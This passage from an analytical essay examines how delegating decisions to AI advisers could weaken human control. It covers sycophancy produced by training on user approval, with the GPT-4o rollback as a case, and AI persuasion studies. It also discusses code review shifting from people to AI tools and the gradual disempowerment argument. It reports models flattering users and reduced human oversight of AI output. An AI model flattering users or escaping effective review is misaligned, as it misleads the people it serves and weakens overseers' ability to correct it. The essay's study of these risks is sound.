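The constant k sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller k lets the LLM change more. Suppose answer A agrees with the user, answer B challenges her, and 60 percent of people prefer A. The two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the LLM originally gave each answer half the time and k is 0.1, the odds of it giving A rise from 1 to about 58. It now agrees with the user 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of people prefer the answer that challenges them.

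The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the mechanism can work even if nobody, on reflection, wants flattery. Social media companies make a similar mistake when they assume that people want whatever they watch. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it flattered users. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check.

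Sharma and his co-authors found that, among more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm only when users notice it.

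However, developers don't have to train on raw approval. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as harmful as answers picked at random, whereas users' ratings had favoured harmful answers.

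What developers ask raters also matters. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues trained several small models to leave more of the judging to the user. Most of the 200 people who compared answers from before and after the training preferred the earlier ones, but when asked which would better help someone develop their own interpretation, people chose the later ones. A developer who asked only which answer people preferred would conclude that users want a machine to decide for them, while one who asked the second question might build an adviser that responds to "Should I take the job?" by asking what has kept the user from saying yes.

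### Better advice and better decisions

In a close study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who use chatbots every day, participants consistently said they felt they had gained control over their lives, and this mattered more to them than doubts about accuracy. Their testimony deserves some weight. A man who has put off a dispute with his landlord for a year because official letters frighten him gains something real if a model helps him write one. But feeling in control is not reliable evidence of being in control. Most of the people who donated their chat histories were wrong about which role they most often gave the model, and in the Science experiments people trusted the flattering model more.

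No trial has yet tested step 5 directly. Researchers could recruit people who face a real choice, have a model recommend an option to each of them, and randomly assign each person to follow either the recommendation or their own inclination. A year or two later, they could compare how the two groups were doing by standards the participants had set in advance. Such a trial may be possible, since Levitt's coin tosses show that people will sometimes let chance decide even whether they leave a job. Choices that change people's standards would still be hard to evaluate this way.

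The evidence supports step 5 less than the models' abilities would suggest. People who advise others for a living rate AI advice above the best advice from an online crowd, and most users in the British trial acted on it. But by the best available measure, getting the advice improved their lives no more than a chat about hobbies did. There was no lasting harm either, which is a reason not to be alarmed when somebody asks a chatbot about a problem at work.

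A defender of step 5 can answer that people are the problem. In the Oxford study, the models did far better alone than with members of the public, so perhaps people should follow the machine's recommendations without interpreting them. That is right for some decisions. If a hospital's records already contain every relevant fact, a patient's guesses may only add errors.

But the models in that study worked alone from complete descriptions, and nobody has written such a description of the woman's life. A model would have to learn from her that her father is ill, that she quarrelled with the manager and how much she would miss her friends. If she leaves out something important or presents the quarrel only from her own side, the recommendation will be worse, whether or not she interprets it afterwards. Even if she handed over the decision, it would still depend on what she noticed, what she chose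 to mention and how honestly she described it.

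## How many individual delegations could weaken human control

The British trial measured how AI advice affected the people who received it. A trial of that kind can't detect effects that appear only when nearly everyone delegates, and some writers on catastrophic risk worry about those effects. They think millions of people, firms and governments could each hand tasks to machines for good reasons and together leave humanity with little control over its future.

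Human control could weaken gradually, with no decisive moment, even if every AI system did roughly what its user asked. By contrast, older warnings, including Harris's, usually involve a machine with its own goals that outwits people, often in a sudden takeover.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence even between elections, because workers can strike and officials can refuse an order. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

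1. A machine becomes cheaper or better than a person at some task, so whoever is responsible for the task hands it over.
2. Rivals who keep using people fall behind, until they hand the task over too.
3. After enough handovers, institutions can run with little human participation.
4. They then have less reason to respond to what people want.
5. People try to regain influence through laws, votes or public opinion, but the same process has weakened those too.

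A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that companies that profit from replacing people also have a reason to press governments and the wider culture to support the replacement. People therefore can't count on politics to protect their place in the economy.

The first two steps are familiar from earlier kinds of automation, but the fourth is hard to test. The closest comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that these countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Even oil states need people as soldiers and officials, so neither result shows what would happen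 if a government needed hardly anyone.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on institutions already responding to people well enough for public pressure to correct them. If they don't, AI may be speeding up an old problem, and protecting the present arrangement would not solve it.

Most of this concerns work and government, and a driver who lets her phone choose the road home gives up no influence over either. But some private delegation affects how institutions treat people. Suppose job applicants start using agents to send 200 tailored applications overnight. Employers who used to read every letter can't keep up, so they have a model screen them. Someone like the woman with the job offer, who writes five careful letters herself, may then find that no person reads them, even though nobody acted foolishly. Authority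 shifts to algorithms here because doing without them has become impractical, even if nobody trusts them, whereas Harari expects it to shift as people come to trust them.

### When checking becomes the slowest step

The employers' difficulty is that machines write faster than people can read. Suppose a clerk spends m minutes producing a letter and r minutes checking it. If she stops checking, her output goes up by a factor of:

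(m + r) / m = 1 + r/m

If a worker takes 60 minutes to write a letter and 15 to check it, skipping the check makes her 1.25 times as productive. If a machine writes the letter in one minute and she still takes 15 to check it, skipping the check makes her 16 times as productive. A firm therefore gains far more by dropping the check when a machine does the writing, even though the check is as useful as before.

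The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. A firm that loses customers over errors in unchecked letters may do worse than a rival that still checks. Competition should therefore remove only the checks that cost a firm more than they save it. This does little to protect an applicant whom an unchecked program wrongly rejects, because the firm doesn't bear that harm.

Software companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. He set the target in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before the company adopts them. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

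Output per developer did roughly double, after ten months. Because more people were also contributing, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Scaling these percentages to the volume of work gives a fuller picture:

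| Changes, per 100 in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | about 260 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | about 99 |

People at the company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that nobody looked at had grown about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

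Code quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts, where developers undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of changes that the company adopted, as essentially flat, though a footnote gives figures of 91 percent before and 85 percent after. They don't treat that rate as good evidence of quality, since the review that decides what to merge had changed. None of these measures would detect faults that surface later, or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Still, automated review may have been good enough for many of the changes.

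However, the argument about control doesn't depend on quality falling. Good results make it easier to stop checking, and a revert rate doesn't show whether anyone at the company still understands its software. The researchers also didn't study competition between firms. The pressure at this company came from its own management, so the claim that rivals win by dropping review remains a reasonable guess.

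Public code shows a similar tendency, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent for the same kind of contributor before agents arrived.

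*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the opposite for changes made without AI.

Using AI to help review code has not clearly solved the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, but the results did not show that this removed the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they were already overwhelmed.

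### When many people get the same advice

A careers adviser who makes a mistake misleads a few clients, while a popular model can give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to retrain for a certain trade, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting bad advice. On average, 100 of them will. How far the actual number strays from 100 depends on ρ, the correlation between one person's bad advice and another's. With n for the number of people and p for the chance of bad advice:

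standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the number of people who get bad advice will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 95. If ρ is 1, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 people do. No one's own risk is higher than before, so no one has a selfish reason to look for a different adviser. But a town can cope with 100 failed careers more easily than with 1,000 at once.

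Advice can also become bad because too many people follow it. If a model recommends the same distant city to everyone in the woman's line of work, rents there will rise and its forecast of her rent will be too low. She couldn't discover this by reading her own conversation, however carefully.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that would determine how alike people's choices become, including how many companies supply the models, how similar the models are, how far they adapt to each user, and how often people act on what they read. Several of these could change quickly in either direction.

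The evidence of growing similarity is strongest for writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes randomised trials in which help from an LLM made people's texts more alike and could also influence the views they expressed. It cites earlier work in which texts converged even when people used models from different companies. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the effect could reinforce itself, because models learn the most typical patterns in human text, people absorb those patterns, and later models learn from what those people write. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices also become less distinctive and less diverse when LLM-based agents make them.

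*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people discuss a dilemma with a model and then write advice about it. Their advice reused more phrases from their own conversation than the topic would explain, but people who had used the same company's model did not write detectably more similar advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision that economists often study. The chatbot flattered them, yet on average people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. This should reassure anyone who fears that chatbots drive people to extremes, but homogenisation would also produce this result.

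As people's judgements become more alike, human control weakens mainly because people are less able to correct a model's mistakes. Friends can correct a mistake if they think for themselves or use different sources, but not if they all asked the same model. There is good evidence that LLMs make people's writing more alike, but it is still unknown whether they do the same to decisions about jobs and marriages.

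### Influence over millions of users

Shared advice also gives power to whoever controls it. A company could make its model slightly favour an employer that pays it, or its owner's political position. Suppose ten million people ask a model which of two similar jobs to take, and a small change in its instructions moves 2 percent of them from one to the other. That would change 200,000 decisions, and no single user would notice anything odd. Sharma and his co-authors found severe potential for distortion in only a tiny fraction of Claude conversations, but they rated conversations one at a time, which would not reveal a slight bias across all of them.

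Whether models are persuasive enough for this depends partly on speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for them. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

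The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made AI write at a human pace and length, its lead disappeared against debaters who had since received extra coaching. Slowing the systems also cut their checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. Here, speed gives AI more influence over people's decisions without improving those decisions.

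People who talked to an AI system also gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than people who chatted about something unrelated. Professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them. Nobody has tested over a period of years whether consulting the same model every day makes a person easier to persuade, because each conversation could renew the effect, or harder, because she would learn the model's habits.

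Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, even if everybody had equal access, such power could go to the companies that supply the models as well as to users, because suppliers decide which positions a model will argue for. A crude example of one change reaching many people came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place, but a slight preference for one employer would be much harder to spot.

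### Whether people would take decisions back

Someone who regrets relying on an app can delete it, and a company can bring back human review. At the software company in the study by He and colleagues, people would need to review about 31 percent more changes than they did in April 2026 to restore the old 89 percent coverage. They would need to write about 86 percent more reviews with comments to restore the old share of those reviews. That would be expensive but possible, and the company could also produce fewer changes.

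Taking a decision back is harder when other people have adapted to the delegation. An applicant can dismiss her AI agent, but she can't make employers start reading application letters again. Cars changed towns in a similar way. No household had to buy one, but once shops and offices had moved to places that people could reach only by road, giving up the car became hard. Cities have since reversed some of this by closing streets to traffic and building tramlines, but that took decades and needed governments that still answered to the public.

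Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out most of the human responses that would slow the process down, such as strikes, political movements and dislike of the technology. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could set off resistance long before they are able to.

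Kulveit and his co-authors do consider resistance, but argue that economic pressure would undermine it. People have seldom given up power or income without a fight, so history supports Jedlička's expectation of resistance more than it supports a smooth loss of human control. However, he also expects that such resistance could cause serious social conflict.

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this path to catastrophe less plausible than a takeover by power-seeking AI or a human coup aided by AI. One reason it gives is that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose influence, while those who choose products that help them will gain it. This kind of correction works best when people can see the harm and trace its cause, as with a diet that makes them ill, so it works poorly when a persuader's false claims feel as informative as true ones.

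Competition between providers should help with some of this. A user who catches a model favouring one employer can switch to another company's model, and a journalist can put the same question to five models and publish the differences. But competition discourages only faults that customers notice and dislike, and people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the model that flattered them. It also can't correct a mistake that all the models share. There seems to be no direct test of whether competition keeps AI advice honest.

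People also worried about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Large organisations took decisions away from individuals long before computers existed. Neither left humanity powerless, which is some reason for calm. But a book can't do its reader's work, and companies and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them. The gradual argument is about what happens when people are no longer needed, so the earlier cases can't settle it. They do show that such fears come easily, and that predictions of helplessness deserve as much scrutiny as predictions of progress.

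### Advisers loyal to their users

If everybody had an AI adviser that served only its user, with no advertisers, flattery or political agenda, providers could not use it to steer people. It could also give individuals a strength they have never had. A tenant in a dispute with a large landlord usually has no lawyer, and competent free legal advice might help her more than switching from a good lawyer to a brilliant one would help the landlord.

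Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that such advisers would help, but thinks they would not be enough. Companies and states would get AI representatives too, and could pay for far more computing. At present, individuals and corporations both rely on human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit a corporation. But he expects a cheap personal model to lose to a corporate one running at full power. A company's systems could also share information and work towards one plan, while millions of personal advisers would each pursue different aims.

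How much this matters depends on how much extra intelligence helps in a dispute. A cleverer opponent may gain little if a contract plainly entitles the tenant to her deposit, but a lot if the two sides are bargaining over something with no fixed answer. Kulveit admits that there is no good theory of this yet, and that his group had to scale down its experiments on bargaining between AI systems for lack of money.

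The opposite view is that handing decisions to trustworthy machines would be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably serves the people it works for, could increase their effective control. A woman whose AI adviser gets her father the care he is entitled to has more control over her life, even though she didn't fill in the forms. That seems right when she knows what she wants and can tell whether she got it. Kulveit objects that economic arguments of this general kind overlook where people's preferences come from. If machines produce most of what she reads and watches, they will help form the wishes her adviser then faithfully carries out.

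Making AI agents loyal to their users also wouldn't stop those users from competing with each other. A job seeker's agent would send 200 applications to improve its user's chances, and an employer's screening program would reject most of them without a person reading them. Both would be serving their users, but applicants and employers would still be stuck with a system that neither wanted. Changing it would take an agreement that binds everyone, such as a limit on applications or a right to have a person read them. Kulveit similarly concludes that people will need both advisers of their own and something like a state committed to strengthening its citizens.
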